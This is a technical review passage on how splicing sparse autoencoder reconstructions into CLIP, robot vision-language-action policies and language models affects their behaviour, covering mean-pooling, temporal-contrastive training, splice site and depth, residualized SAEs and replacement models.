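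Before that last step, with α = λ(γ − 1), the new vector is

x′ = x + αDz = x + α(x − b) − α(x − x̂)

The offset b is close to the average image vector, so the second term exaggerates whatever sets this image apart from the average. The third term subtracts a fraction α of the reconstruction error. If α is 0.2 and the error is half as long as the image's distance from the average, the third term is a tenth of that distance. Replacing the image vector with its reconstruction would remove the whole error, five times as much.

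Chatzoudis and colleagues compared VS2 with three variants that classify images from the SAE's reconstruction. These are the accuracies for the smaller of two CLIP models:

| Images | Original CLIP | Variants using the reconstruction | VS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 61.1% | 58.0% to 62.7% | 64.5% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.8% | 47.5% to 49.4% | 52.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (varied objects) | 56.6% | 30.6% to 39.5% | 58.1% |

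On Tiny-ImageNet, using the reconstruction lowered performance by 17 to 26 points, while adding the edit to the original vector raised it by 1.5 points. The drop came from discarding the reconstruction error rather than from the edit.

But the gain is weak evidence that the dictionary is useful. If the SAE were perfect, the error term would be zero and the new vector would be x + α(x − b), which anyone could compute from the average image without training an SAE.

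Steering can still lower accuracy when the SAE reconstructs an image badly, as it may with images unlike its training data. Chatzoudis and colleagues therefore skip the edit when an image's FVU is too high, and let CLIP classify the original vector. They compute each image's FVU as the squared error divided by the image's squared distance from the average, which requires no labels. The formula supports this check because the useful term is about 1/√FVU times as long as the error term. It is five times as long at an FVU of 0.04, but only twice as long at 0.25.

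The gate checks each image separately, but it measures only the size of the error. An image can pass with a small error that points from one bird species toward another. An image with a nearly perfect reconstruction can also pass and then be steered toward the wrong class, because the features that matter most for rebuilding an image don't always identify it. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar images to decide which features to amplify, the largest gain in accuracy rose from 4.1 points to 21.4.

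## Pooling tokens before encoding

The worst failures among robot policies that ran on SAE reconstructions came from mean-pooled SAEs, which encode only the average of several tokens' activations. Pooling is convenient because one short list of features describes many tokens, and it can work well for someone who only wants to read the features. But when the reconstruction goes back into the model, pooling can destroy the model's behavior without raising the SAE's error.

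### What averaging removes

At each step, the part of π0.5 that generates movements processes 50 action tokens, one for each of the next 50 movements. A mean-pooled SAE handles them like this:

1. Average the 50 activations into one vector, μ.
2. Encode μ into a few active features.
3. Decode the features into μ̂, a reconstruction of the average.
4. Write μ̂ to all 50 positions.

For n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the average squared error of this procedure is

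(1/n) Σ‖xᵢ − μ̂‖² = (1/n) Σ‖xᵢ − μ‖² + ‖μ − μ̂‖²

The first term on the right is the spread of the tokens around their average, and the second is the error in rebuilding the average. There is no cross term because the tokens' deviations from their average add up to zero. A pooled SAE's training loss contains only the second term.

Suppose two tokens have activations of +1 and −1. Their average is 0. If the SAE reconstructs this average perfectly, the training loss is 0, but both tokens now have an activation of 0, so the squared error for each token is 1. The pairs (−1, +1) and (0, 0) also average to 0, so the later layers receive the same input in all three cases. A larger dictionary wouldn't help, because averaging removes the differences between these pairs before the encoder runs.

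### What the reported error refers to

Grant and colleagues report a normalized error of at most 0.05 for π0.5, but don't say whether they compared the reconstructions with the average or with the individual tokens. Elsewhere, they explain that a mean-pooled SAE is trained to reconstruct the mean of the positions, so they probably used the average. If so, the 0.05 doesn't account for any of the differences between the individual tokens and their average.

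A low error against the individual tokens would not have been much better evidence that the SAE preserves the differences between them. Suppose the two tokens have values 1 and −1 at one moment and 11 and 9 at another. A perfect pooled SAE returns the means, 0 and 10, so every token is off by 1 and the mean squared error is 1. The variance of the four values around their overall mean of 5 is 26, which gives an FVU of 1/26, or about 0.04. The FVU is this low even though the SAE has erased every difference between tokens at the same moment, because most of the variance is between moments.

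The training complicates this because Grant and colleagues "normalized each position separately", which probably means that they subtracted each position's average over the training data and rescaled the result. In the example, the first position averages 6 and the second averages 4. After subtraction, both positions have the values −5 and +5, so pooling loses nothing, and adding the averages back restores all four activations exactly.

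This works only for differences that stay the same over time. If the tokens at the second moment were 9 and 11 instead, both positions would average 5, and the procedure would again return 0 and 10 for both. Grant and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the normalization before writing the vectors back. If they did, π0.5 kept the constant differences between positions and failed because it lost the differences that change over time.

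### Three kinds of SAE in five robot policies

Grant and colleagues compared pooled SAEs with two other kinds in five vision-language-action models. The first encodes each token separately. The second, which they call temporal-contrastive, does too, but has an extra training term that makes feature values at successive time steps more alike. All three are TopK SAEs with k = 64, trained only on activations from successful attempts.

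They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with each SAE's reconstruction, without adding back the reconstruction error, and ran the policy on tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 manipulation tasks. π0.5 made 1,440 attempts with each kind of SAE, spread over 18 layers and four groups of tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over layers. The last column is the normalized reconstruction error of the per-token SAEs.

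| Policy | Untouched | Per-token | Temporal-contrastive | Mean-pooled | Per-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 71.5% | 3.3% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 46.2% | 7.3% | 0.072 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 23.5% | 80.4% | 0.008 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 0.010 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 35.1% | 66.4% | 0.002 |

Pooling severely reduced task success for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. With pooled SAEs, π0.5 succeeded in at most 8.1% of attempts in any of the four groups of tasks. In a larger run on the group with the longest tasks, it succeeded in 1,748 of 2,500 attempts with per-token SAEs and 9 of 2,500 with pooled ones. The other three policies did about as well with pooled SAEs as with per-token ones, or better.

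Reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict these results. X-VLA's per-token error was one ninth of OpenVLA-OFT's, but X-VLA lost 45 percentage points of success and OpenVLA-OFT lost 15. Among the other four policies, larger errors did go with larger losses. Still, ranking the policies by error would have made X-VLA look like the second safest to splice, when it actually lost the most success.

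A lower error does not always mean a higher success rate, even within one policy. In GR00T, the temporal-contrastive SAEs had a slightly lower error than the per-token SAEs (0.008 compared with 0.010) but also a slightly lower success rate. Across policies, π0.5 almost always failed with pooled SAEs whose reported error was at most 0.05, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80% of attempts with per-token SAEs whose error was 0.072.

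### Why some policies tolerate pooling

Grant and colleagues attribute the failure of π0.5 to the average no longer distinguishing between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. This description of averaging can't be quite right, because the SAE computes a new average at every step, which can still change as the task proceeds. Pooling certainly removes information about how the 50 planned movements differ from one another. The tokens may differ even more in OpenVLA-OFT, which has 56 action tokens for eight movements of seven numbers each, so an average probably mixes tokens for the gripper with tokens for the arm's position.

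How a policy generates movements doesn't explain whether it fails under pooling. π0.5 uses flow matching, which turns random numbers into movements over several passes. Pooling could be especially harmful there because each token needs to retain information about its own random starting point. But X-VLA and GR00T also use flow matching and mostly still work with pooling, while OpenVLA-OFT fails even though it predicts movements directly.

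Grant and colleagues conclude that X-VLA, GR00T and SmolVLA have nearly the same activation at every action token. They infer this from the success rates and don't report how much the activations vary around their average, which would test it directly. Similar tokens would also not explain why X-VLA did 30 points better with pooled SAEs than with per-token ones. If all its tokens were identical, both kinds of SAE would receive the same inputs and should do about equally well. One possible explanation is that per-token SAEs make slightly different errors at each position, while a pooled SAE makes the same error at all of them, and X-VLA is sensitive to the differences.

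X-VLA and GR00T don't tolerate pooling everywhere, since both almost always failed with pooled SAEs in the single settings used to test residual write-back.

### Signals that survive averaging and signals that don't

Parts of the same policy can differ in how well they tolerate pooling. π0.5 has a vision-language stack, which processes the camera images and the instruction, and a separate stack that generates movements. Pooled SAEs ruined performance at every layer of the movement stack. In the vision-language stack, they reduced the success rate to zero at layers 0 to 12 and to 5% at layer 13, but it stayed between 60% and 85% at layers 14 to 17, compared with 87.5% normally. Each of these figures comes from only 20 attempts.

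Grant and colleagues suggest that activations late in the vision-language stack hardly vary by position. Another explanation is that π0.5's movement stack draws on the vision-language tokens at every layer, so most of their information has already reached it before a splice at layer 14. Late pooling might therefore do little damage even if the tokens there are very different from one another.

The opposite happens in X-VLA and GR00T, where the movement-generating layers tolerate pooling but the signal specifying the task does not. To show this, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, after which X-VLA completed the intended task in 2 of 90 attempts and GR00T in 3 of 100. They then measured the difference in activations between the real instruction and the filler at each position. Adding this difference in the language-processing part of the policy restored the goal,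 even though the instruction was still filler.

They repeated the test with the difference averaged over positions, and with SAE reconstructions. These are the numbers of successes for the first language layer of X-VLA and for layer 6 of GR00T's language model:

| Signal added to the activations | X-VLA (of 90) | GR00T (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate difference for each position | 50 | 93 |
| The same, rebuilt by a per-token SAE | 54 | 88 |
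| Average difference, without an SAE | 14 | 24 |
| Average difference, rebuilt by a pooled SAE | 2 | 10 |
| Random direction of the same size | 3 | 10 |

This experiment comes close to separating the two terms of the error formula. Averaging without an SAE lowered X-VLA's successes from 50 to 14. Adding the pooled SAE removed what was left, and the result was no better than a random direction. Most of the loss therefore came from averaging, which a better dictionary could not undo. Per-token SAEs preserved the signal well here, but at layer 2 of GR00T's language model they reduced successes from 94 to 66.

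In π0.5, the goal signal survives averaging. Adding a single direction averaged over the instruction's positions succeeded in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. In SmolVLA, an averaged direction never worked, although separate differences for each position worked in 26 of 50 attempts. A policy can therefore need separate vectors for its movements but not for its goal, or the reverse. A successful test of pooling at one site is weak evidence that pooling will work at another.

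### SmolVLA's partial splice

SmolVLA's success rate was almost the same with no SAE, a per-token SAE and a pooled SAE. This is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because Grant and colleagues replaced only the output of a layer's MLP in SmolVLA, whose code bypasses the function they would normally intercept. In the other four policies, they replaced the layer's full output, which is the whole residual stream at that point. SmolVLA's residual stream kept everything that earlier layers and the attention component had added, including the differences between tokens.

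When Grant and colleagues set the output of one MLP in SmolVLA's movement-generating stack to zero, the model still succeeded in about 57% of attempts, averaged over layers and tasks, compared with 67% normally. Zeroing the full output of any one layer in X-VLA, or in GR00T's movement-generating stack, reduced success to zero. Since removing an MLP's output lowered SmolVLA's success by only about ten percentage points, a reconstruction that loses the differences between tokens may do little harm.

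The pooled result is still informative. Success was 66.4% with pooled SAEs, higher than with the MLP output deleted, so the average seems to carry most of what the MLP contributes. The splice could also have done serious damage, since the temporal-contrastive SAEs lowered SmolVLA's success to 35.1%, well below the level with no MLP output. But the experiment doesn't show that SmolVLA would tolerate pooling of its residual stream, which the comparison with π0.5 requires.

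### Making successive codes alike

Grant and colleagues tested the temporal-contrastive SAEs to see whether using temporal information would close the gap between pooled and per-token SAEs. They adapted the method from Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla and colleagues developed for language models. The idea is that meaning changes more slowly than individual words, so features that stay similar from one token to the next are more likely to represent meaning.

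In a language model, the neighbors are adjacent tokens. In the robot policies, Grant and colleagues compared the same token position at two successive time steps. The training loss is

loss = squared error + α × contrastive term

with α = 1. For each pair i of successive codes, where a code is the SAE's list of feature values, the contrastive term is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the later code of pair i and the earlier code of pair j. The term is small when a later code is similar to the earlier code in its own pair and unlike the earlier codes in other pairs. The full loss also compares each earlier code with the later codes in the same way.

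The contrastive term keeps falling until successive codes point in exactly the same direction. In a batch of 512 pairs where unrelated codes have a similarity of 0, the term is about 5.38 when each code has a similarity of 0.857 with its predecessor. It is about 5.24 at a similarity of 0.997 and slightly lower at 1. Only the squared error counteracts this, because keeping it low requires codes that reflect real changes in the activation.

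At layer 8 of π0.5, successive per-token codes had an average similarity of 0.857, and the contrastive training raised this to 0.997. For two codes of equal length, that reduces the difference between them from about 53% of their length to about 8%. Successive codes already shared most of their active features before this training, so raising their similarity only required making the features' values more alike. Grant and colleagues believe that the policy had used the small changes this removed to track how far the task had progressed. This would fit the results for π0.5, whose success on the longest tasks fell from 70.3% with per-token SAEs to 46.7%, by far the largest drop among its four groups of tasks.

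The pooled SAE's codes had a similarity of 0.852, almost the same as the per-token SAE's. Pooling therefore does a different kind of damage from contrastive training, which removes differences between moments at one position. Pooling instead removes differences between positions at one moment.

Success fell in all five policies, but the cause is clearer in some than in others. In OpenVLA-OFT, there was too little training data, similarity reached only 0.717, and reconstruction error rose from 0.072 to 0.342. In SmolVLA, the error rose from 0.002 to 0.108. Poor reconstruction alone could explain why success fell in these two policies, even if pooling didn't remove small changes between steps. The evidence that it did remove them is better in π0.5 and GR00T, where reconstruction error stayed below 0.03.

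The result also doesn't count against Temporal SAEs in general. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train such an SAE with the contrastive term on only 20% of the features, which leaves the rest free to represent details that change quickly. Grant and colleagues applied the term to all the features and left out the nested decoder that goes with this division. They also tried only one value of α, and acknowledge that a smaller one might work better.

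### Pooling for reading

Language model researchers often pool tokens for a different purpose, to describe a long text with a few features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. They used the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and dictionaries of 32,768 features, with 128 active at once.

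One advantage of pooling is that it makes attribution graphs smaller. With 128 features per token in each layer, a graph across four layers would have about 128,000 candidate nodes for a 250-token conversation. If the conversation has ten turns, using turn-averaged features reduces this to about 5,000.

Turn-averaged features also describe a turn more completely than per-token features. Der and colleagues had a language model compare lists of features with a structured summary of each turn, and turn-averaged features won 87.9% of the comparisons. In one hand-picked example, a chatbot wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the per-token SAE's features covered only digits and arithmetic. But turn-averaged features won only 49.1% of the comparisons when Der and colleagues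 wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format.

Averaging also lost detail. The judge picked the right turn out of ten 73.9% of the time from turn-averaged features and up to 95.0% of the time from per-token ones. The lost detail is mostly about particular words, so averaging may be a good trade for recognizing the general character of a reply, but a model needs that detail to predict the next word.

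The reconstruction errors show how specialized the two dictionaries are. Der and colleagues divide squared error by the squared length of the activation, so an SAE that always returned zeros would score 1:

| SAE trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |

The 1.799 must be the error from encoding tokens one at a time with a dictionary trained on averages, which is worse than returning zeros. Writing one reconstructed average to every token in a turn would give an error below 1, according to the error formula, because the spread and the squared length of the average add up to the tokens' squared length. The table doesn't include this second error, which is the one that matters for a pooled splice.

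Der and colleagues also tried two designs meant to keep both kinds of information. Both give each token its own vector, which avoids the main flaw of a pooled splice. The first splits each activation into the turn's average and the token's deviation from it, then trains a separate SAE on each part. The sum of the two reconstructions had an error of 0.212. The second uses a single dictionary, with half the features trained to reconstruct the average and the full set trained to reconstruct each token. Its error was 0.167 on single tokens, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's, and 0.116 on averages.

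The turn-averaged SAEs did worst on the measures closest to the model's own computation. Der and colleagues built attribution graphs and calculated how much of the influence on the output passes through features rather than through reconstruction errors. For conversations of two, four and six turns, the combined dictionary scored highest, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE. Their main evaluations don't run the model on reconstructed turns.

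Wang and colleagues pool over shorter stretches of text, from 32 to 512 tokens, in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They train one SAE to reconstruct a passage's average and another to predict the average of a neighboring passage from the same document. High-level features made up 34.8% of the reconstructing SAE's features, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary per-token SAE. In a test of matching passages from the same document that shared few words, the predicting SAE ranked the right passage among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best per-token SAE.

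Pooled features could also recognize reasoning without typical cue words. After the researchers removed words such as "wait", one feature from the reconstructing SAE still detected 66% of passages in which someone revises a plan, while features from the per-token SAEs detected less than 5%. This test somewhat favors pooling because the removed words were the ones that had activated the per-token features. A per-token SAE did best on the original passages across all the kinds of reasoning tested.

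Wang and colleagues describe their SAEs as faithful, but they measure each one against its own target. The reconstructing SAE explains 93.8% of the variance of passage averages, which don't capture how tokens vary within a passage. When an SAE predicts a neighboring passage, they divide its explained variance by that of an ordinary neural network doing the same task. In a version that combines both targets, the prediction explains 67% of the variance, which is 99% of what the ordinary network explains. This ratio is a reasonable way to judge a prediction, but splicing such an output into the model would replace a passage's activations with a prediction about different text.

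Their steering experiments don't test the reconstructions either. Of the SAEs they compared, the reconstructing SAE was the best at pushing generated text toward a chosen concept, but they steered by adding a feature's direction, which preserves the differences between tokens.

Pooling after encoding loses less information than pooling before it. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, encoded each token with an existing Gemma Scope SAE, added up each feature's values over the text, and set each total to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. A simple classifier used these values to detect toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, among other things. It reached F1 scores above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and often did better than a classifier trained on the model's own activations. Swift and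 Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, select training data using the SAE features of the last token instead of an average over tokens, since only the last position can draw on the whole text.

Suppose a dictionary has one feature for positive values and one for negative values. Averaging the two tokens at +1 and −1 before encoding gives 0, which activates neither feature. Encoding them first activates one feature on each token, and summing the results preserves the fact that both values were present but not which token had which. (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) therefore still give the same sum. Detecting toxic language often doesn't require that information, but controlling a robot does, because its movements have to happen in the right order.

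## Where in the network the splice is made, and splices at several layers

SmolVLA may have kept working under pooling only because Grant and colleagues replaced one MLP's output and left the rest of the residual stream alone. In language models too, the damage from a splice depends on its location and on the number of layers spliced at once.

### The residual stream compared with a single component

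An SAE on the residual stream replaces the sum of everything the model has computed so far for a token, while an SAE on an MLP or attention output replaces only one term of that sum and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream vector has a length of 100 and one MLP adds a vector of length 10. If each SAE's error is 30% as long as the vector it reconstructs, the residual-stream error has a length of 30 and the MLP error a length of 3. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error, so the residual-stream error would increase it about 100 times as much if the model were equally sensitive to both error directions. Both SAEs would still have about the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

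Lieberum and colleagues found this pattern in 2024, when they trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the middle layers, FVU was roughly equal across sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They suggest the explanation above and note that replacing the whole residual stream with its average does far more harm than doing the same to one MLP or attention layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found the same difference between sites in the Gemma 3 models.

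*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) expresses a similar contrast in terms of training data. Replacing one MLP of Pythia 160M with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Splicing one SAE into the residual stream raised it to about that of a checkpoint trained on 10%. Loss improves slowly late in training, so even a small rise in loss lowers these percentages a lot. For the small model Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, and a rise to 2.84 to losing 73%.

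Rescaling the damage can hide the difference between sites. Loss recovered, a common score, compares the splice with deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (loss after deletion − loss after splice) / (loss after deletion − original loss)

Loss recovered is useful for comparing SAEs at one site but misleading between sites. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about one Gemma Scope SAE, lists an original loss of 2.94, a loss of 3.05 with the SAE and a loss of 12.44 after deletion, which gives a loss recovered of 0.99. If deleting an MLP raised the loss by only 0.20 and its SAE raised it by 0.02, that SAE would score 0.90, even though it would raise the loss by less than a fifth as much as the Gemma Scope SAE does.

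### Attention outputs in Qwen3

Splicing an SAE into the attention output can damage a model's predictions more than splicing one into the residual stream. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the attention, MLP and residual-stream sites in every layer of two chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. In both models, the attention SAEs generally did the most damage.

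Explained variance predicted this order poorly. In Qwen3-4B it was high for the residual stream and attention but notably lower for MLP outputs in the intermediate layers, even though the MLP SAEs preserved predictions better than the attention SAEs. In Qwen3-1.7B, raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally reduced the damage.

An error in one contribution to the residual stream can do more harm than an error in the whole sum only if it is unusually large or points in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. He et al. suggest that errors in attention outputs have larger effects because these outputs are more closely tied to relationships between tokens. But that explanation should also apply to Gemma, where attention SAEs did less damage than residual-stream SAEs.

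Differences between the two sets of SAEs might explain the discrepancy. Lieberum and colleagues reconstruct the outputs of the separate attention heads before a final matrix combines them, while He and colleagues reconstruct the result after that matrix. Gemma 2 also rescales each attention output to a standard length before adding it to the residual stream, which would correct a reconstruction that has the right direction but the wrong length. The models and training texts differ too, so the cause can't be identified from this comparison.

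The damage also varied with depth in Qwen3-1.7B. The residual-stream and MLP SAEs did little damage in layers 0 and 1, much more in layers 2 to 4, and gradually less after that. He and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily.

### Depth in Llama-3-8B

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal spliced SAEs into the residual stream at eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time. The table shows five of these layers. HellaSwag is a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores about 25%.

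| Spliced layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same most likely token | Loss (bits) | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 5.29 | 63.4% |
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 27.3% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 30.6% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 44.1% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 | 56.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 58.2% |

One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-log units used for the other losses above. The loss is a smoothed form of cross-entropy that limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of 16.97 bits, so the splice at layer 4 left the model only slightly better than guessing at random.

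Results generally improved with depth, but not at every step. KL divergence was slightly lower at layer 24 than at layer 28. Accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, was 64.6% with a splice at layer 24 and 61.9% with one at layer 30, compared with 70.5% for the original model.

An early splice could do more damage than a late one because its reconstruction might be worse or because the remaining layers might enlarge the error. Suppose a splice causes a divergence of 0.5, and each later layer increases it by 10%. The divergence reaches about 6.6 after 27 more layers but only 0.55 after one, even if the two reconstructions are equally good.

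To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the original and spliced activations through the network:

1. Take the original activation and its reconstruction at layer ℓ.
2. Run both through the next h layers.
3. Compare the resulting distributions using KL divergence.
4. Repeat with larger values of h.

The divergence at a horizon h of 0 or 1 mainly reflects the reconstruction itself, and its growth at longer horizons reflects amplification by later layers. If amplification were the only cause, the short-horizon divergence would be about the same wherever the splice was.

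When the reconstruction was spliced in at layer 4 or 8, it immediately caused a noticeable divergence, which grew sharply within one or two layers and eventually exceeded 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the divergence started lower but still grew substantially. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and stayed nearly flat. Later splices therefore seem to cause less divergence both because the reconstructions are better and because the error is amplified less.

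The growth is easier to interpret than the starting values. Activations in early layers are not yet in the form that the model's output step normally receives, so a distribution computed from them may not reliably measure reconstruction quality. Equal short-horizon divergences at layers 4 and 28 wouldn't necessarily mean equally good reconstructions.

These SAEs would also do less damage if used as designed. Their developers trained them with 192 active features, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest, to match sparsity across the models in the study. Discarding two thirds of the active features probably made every reconstruction worse, and may have hurt some layers more than others. The texts were also only 32 tokens long. The experiment is good evidence that depth can matter greatly, but not that an ordinary SAE at layer 4 would ruin Llama-3-8B.

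In GPT-2 small, by contrast, a splice at layer 6 raised the smoothed loss by only about 0.2 bits, from 7.19 to 7.39, and depth had little effect. The limit of 64 features may partly explain the difference from Llama, since the GPT-2 SAEs had no fixed number of active features.

Other measurements count against a general rule that later layers are better. In the GPT-2 experiments by Braun and colleagues, ordinary SAEs did less damage at layer 2 than at layers 6 and 10, despite using fewer active features. Qwen3-1.7B had its best early results in layers 0 and 1, which the Llama experiment didn't test.

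### Clean and altered inputs

Splicing at several layers raises a question that a single splice doesn't: which activations should the later SAEs encode? Researchers use two procedures.

- In teacher-forced replacement, they first run the original model and save its activations. Every SAE then encodes the clean activation from its own layer, whatever the earlier splices have done.
- In sequential replacement, they run the model once and splice as they go. Each SAE encodes the activation that actually reaches it, including the effects of earlier splices.

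Teacher-forced replacement tests how well each SAE handles the kind of activation it was trained on. Sequential replacement, which tests whether the SAEs can run together, is usually harder because an earlier reconstruction can give a later SAE an unfamiliar input, and the later SAE may then make a larger error.

In a teacher-forced test of residual-stream SAEs, only the last reconstruction affects the output if researchers replace the activation of every token, because each splice overwrites everything before it. Splicing ordinary SAEs into layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 then gives the same predictions as splicing one into layer 18 alone. By contrast, the error from each MLP splice enters the residual stream and stays there.

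Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measure how splices interact by comparing their joint damage with the sum of their separate effects. They call the difference overinteraction:

overinteraction = delta loss with all splices − sum of the delta losses with one splice each

If two splices raise the loss by 0.3 and 0.2 separately and by 0.6 together, overinteraction is 0.1. If they raise it by 0.4 together, overinteraction is −0.1. A negative value means the splices raise the loss less together than the sum of their separate increases. This can happen when two SAEs lose the same information, since the later SAE can't remove what the earlier one already removed.

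An overinteraction near zero means that the joint damage is predictable from single splices, but that damage can still be large. For example, two splices that each raise the loss by 2 and together raise it by 4 have an overinteraction of zero.

### Training each SAE on what is new

Much of the residual stream at one layer is simply carried forward from earlier layers. SAEs trained separately on each layer have to learn this shared content again and again. Poduval and colleagues instead train each later SAE only on what a linear formula can't predict from the previous selected layer:

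r = x₂ − (Ax₁ + c)

Here x₁ is the activation at the earlier layer, x₂ is the activation at the later one, and A and c are a matrix and an offset fitted in advance. The SAE reconstructs r, and the reconstruction of the later activation is

x̂₂ = Ax̂₁ + c + r̂

The result is called a residualized SAE, or ReSAE. Suppose the activations are single numbers, with A = 0.9 and c = 0. If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 9.5, the formula predicts 9 and the SAE has to encode only the remaining 0.5. Now suppose an earlier splice changes x₁ from 10 to 8, and x₂ falls to 7.7. An ordinary SAE receives 7.7 instead of 9.5. A ReSAE subtracts the new prediction of 7.2 and still receives 0.5, so its input looks like its training data. This makes it less likely to add a large error of its own, though it doesn't repair the earlier one.

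Poduval and colleagues tested this on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 features per dictionary and k between 40 and 320. At every k, ordinary SAEs explained more variance (0.823 to 0.902, compared with 0.780 to 0.864 for ReSAEs), but ReSAEs gave lower cross-entropy in the teacher-forced test. At k = 320, their cross-entropy was 2.398, close to the original model's 2.260.

Sequential replacement gave a more mixed result. Ordinary SAEs were better when k was very low, but ReSAEs were better at k = 160 and 320. Poduval and colleagues suggest that a ReSAE with too few active features can't encode what is new at its layer, and that the linear formula can't supply the missing information.

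Ordinary SAEs had large negative overinteraction, especially at low k, while overinteraction in ReSAEs was much closer to zero from k = 80 upward. But ReSAEs did not do better than ordinary SAEs on sequential cross-entropy until k = 160, which illustrates why the size of the damage and its predictability need to be measured separately.

ReSAEs had a clearer advantage in Gemma 2 9B. With k = 160 and three spacings between the selected layers, sequential replacement raised cross-entropy by 0.743 to 1.093 with ReSAEs and by 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary SAEs. Under teacher forcing, which gives each SAE clean inputs, the rise with ReSAEs was 0.026 to 0.058, less than a tenth of the sequential rise at every spacing. A good score with clean inputs is therefore weak evidence that several SAEs will work together.

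Poduval and colleagues interpret ReSAEs' lower explained variance and better cross-entropy as a sign that ReSAEs capture directions the model uses, rather than those it only carries forward. The number of active features could also explain the result. An ordinary SAE at layer 18 of Pythia builds its reconstruction from k features. A ReSAE's reconstruction there also includes what the earlier SAEs encoded, so it can draw on up to 4k features, or 1,280 when k is 320. Comparing the ReSAE with an ordinary SAE that has 1,280 active features at layer 18 would show how much of the gain comes from the training target.

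ReSAE features were better for recognizing concepts from a few features, but on Pythia they were usually worse for removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the useful information.

### Replacement models

A replacement model splices in sparse components in place of every MLP. Researchers use transcoders for this because an SAE on an MLP's output needs the original MLP to run first.

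The replacement models behind attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders, so features from several layers contribute to each MLP output. If zᵢ is the list of feature values at layer i, the substitute for the MLP output at layer j is

ŷⱼ = D₁→ⱼz₁ + D₂→ⱼz₂ + … + Dⱼ→ⱼzⱼ + bⱼ

where each D is a separate decoder matrix. At each layer, the model runs attention as usual, computes that layer's features from the residual stream, adds up the contributions from all the features so far and puts the sum in place of the MLP's output. This is sequential replacement, since each set of features comes from a residual stream that earlier substitutions have already changed.

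The best-known published figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who found that an 18-layer model with a substitution at every layer agreed with the original model on the most likely next token 50% of the time. Barez and colleagues still cite it in their 2026 survey as a limit of fully replaced models. Small losses at each layer could produce this result. If each of the 18 substitutions independently changed the top token on 4% of prompts, and later changes never reversed earlier ones, agreement would fall to about 48%.

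A single residual-stream splice at layer 28 of Llama-3-8B also left agreement at about 50%. The models, prompts and sparsity differ, so the two interventions may not be equally harmful. But the number of replaced components is a poor measure of how much of a model's computation has changed.

The choice of layers to replace also matters in vision models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports tests on ViT-B/32, an image model that divides each picture into patches and uses one extra token to summarize the whole picture. Replacing only the late MLPs kept classification accuracy close to the original, but replacing the MLPs at every layer for every token lowered it. Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders behaved very similarly. Late replacement may work well partly because errors on patch tokens have few remaining layers in which to affect the summary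 token.

Better reconstruction of the MLPs doesn't guarantee a better replacement model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, pruned MLPs had a lower KL divergence than transcoders despite a higher FVU. Adding more terms to the pruned MLPs' linear correction lowered the FVU but didn't change the KL divergence.

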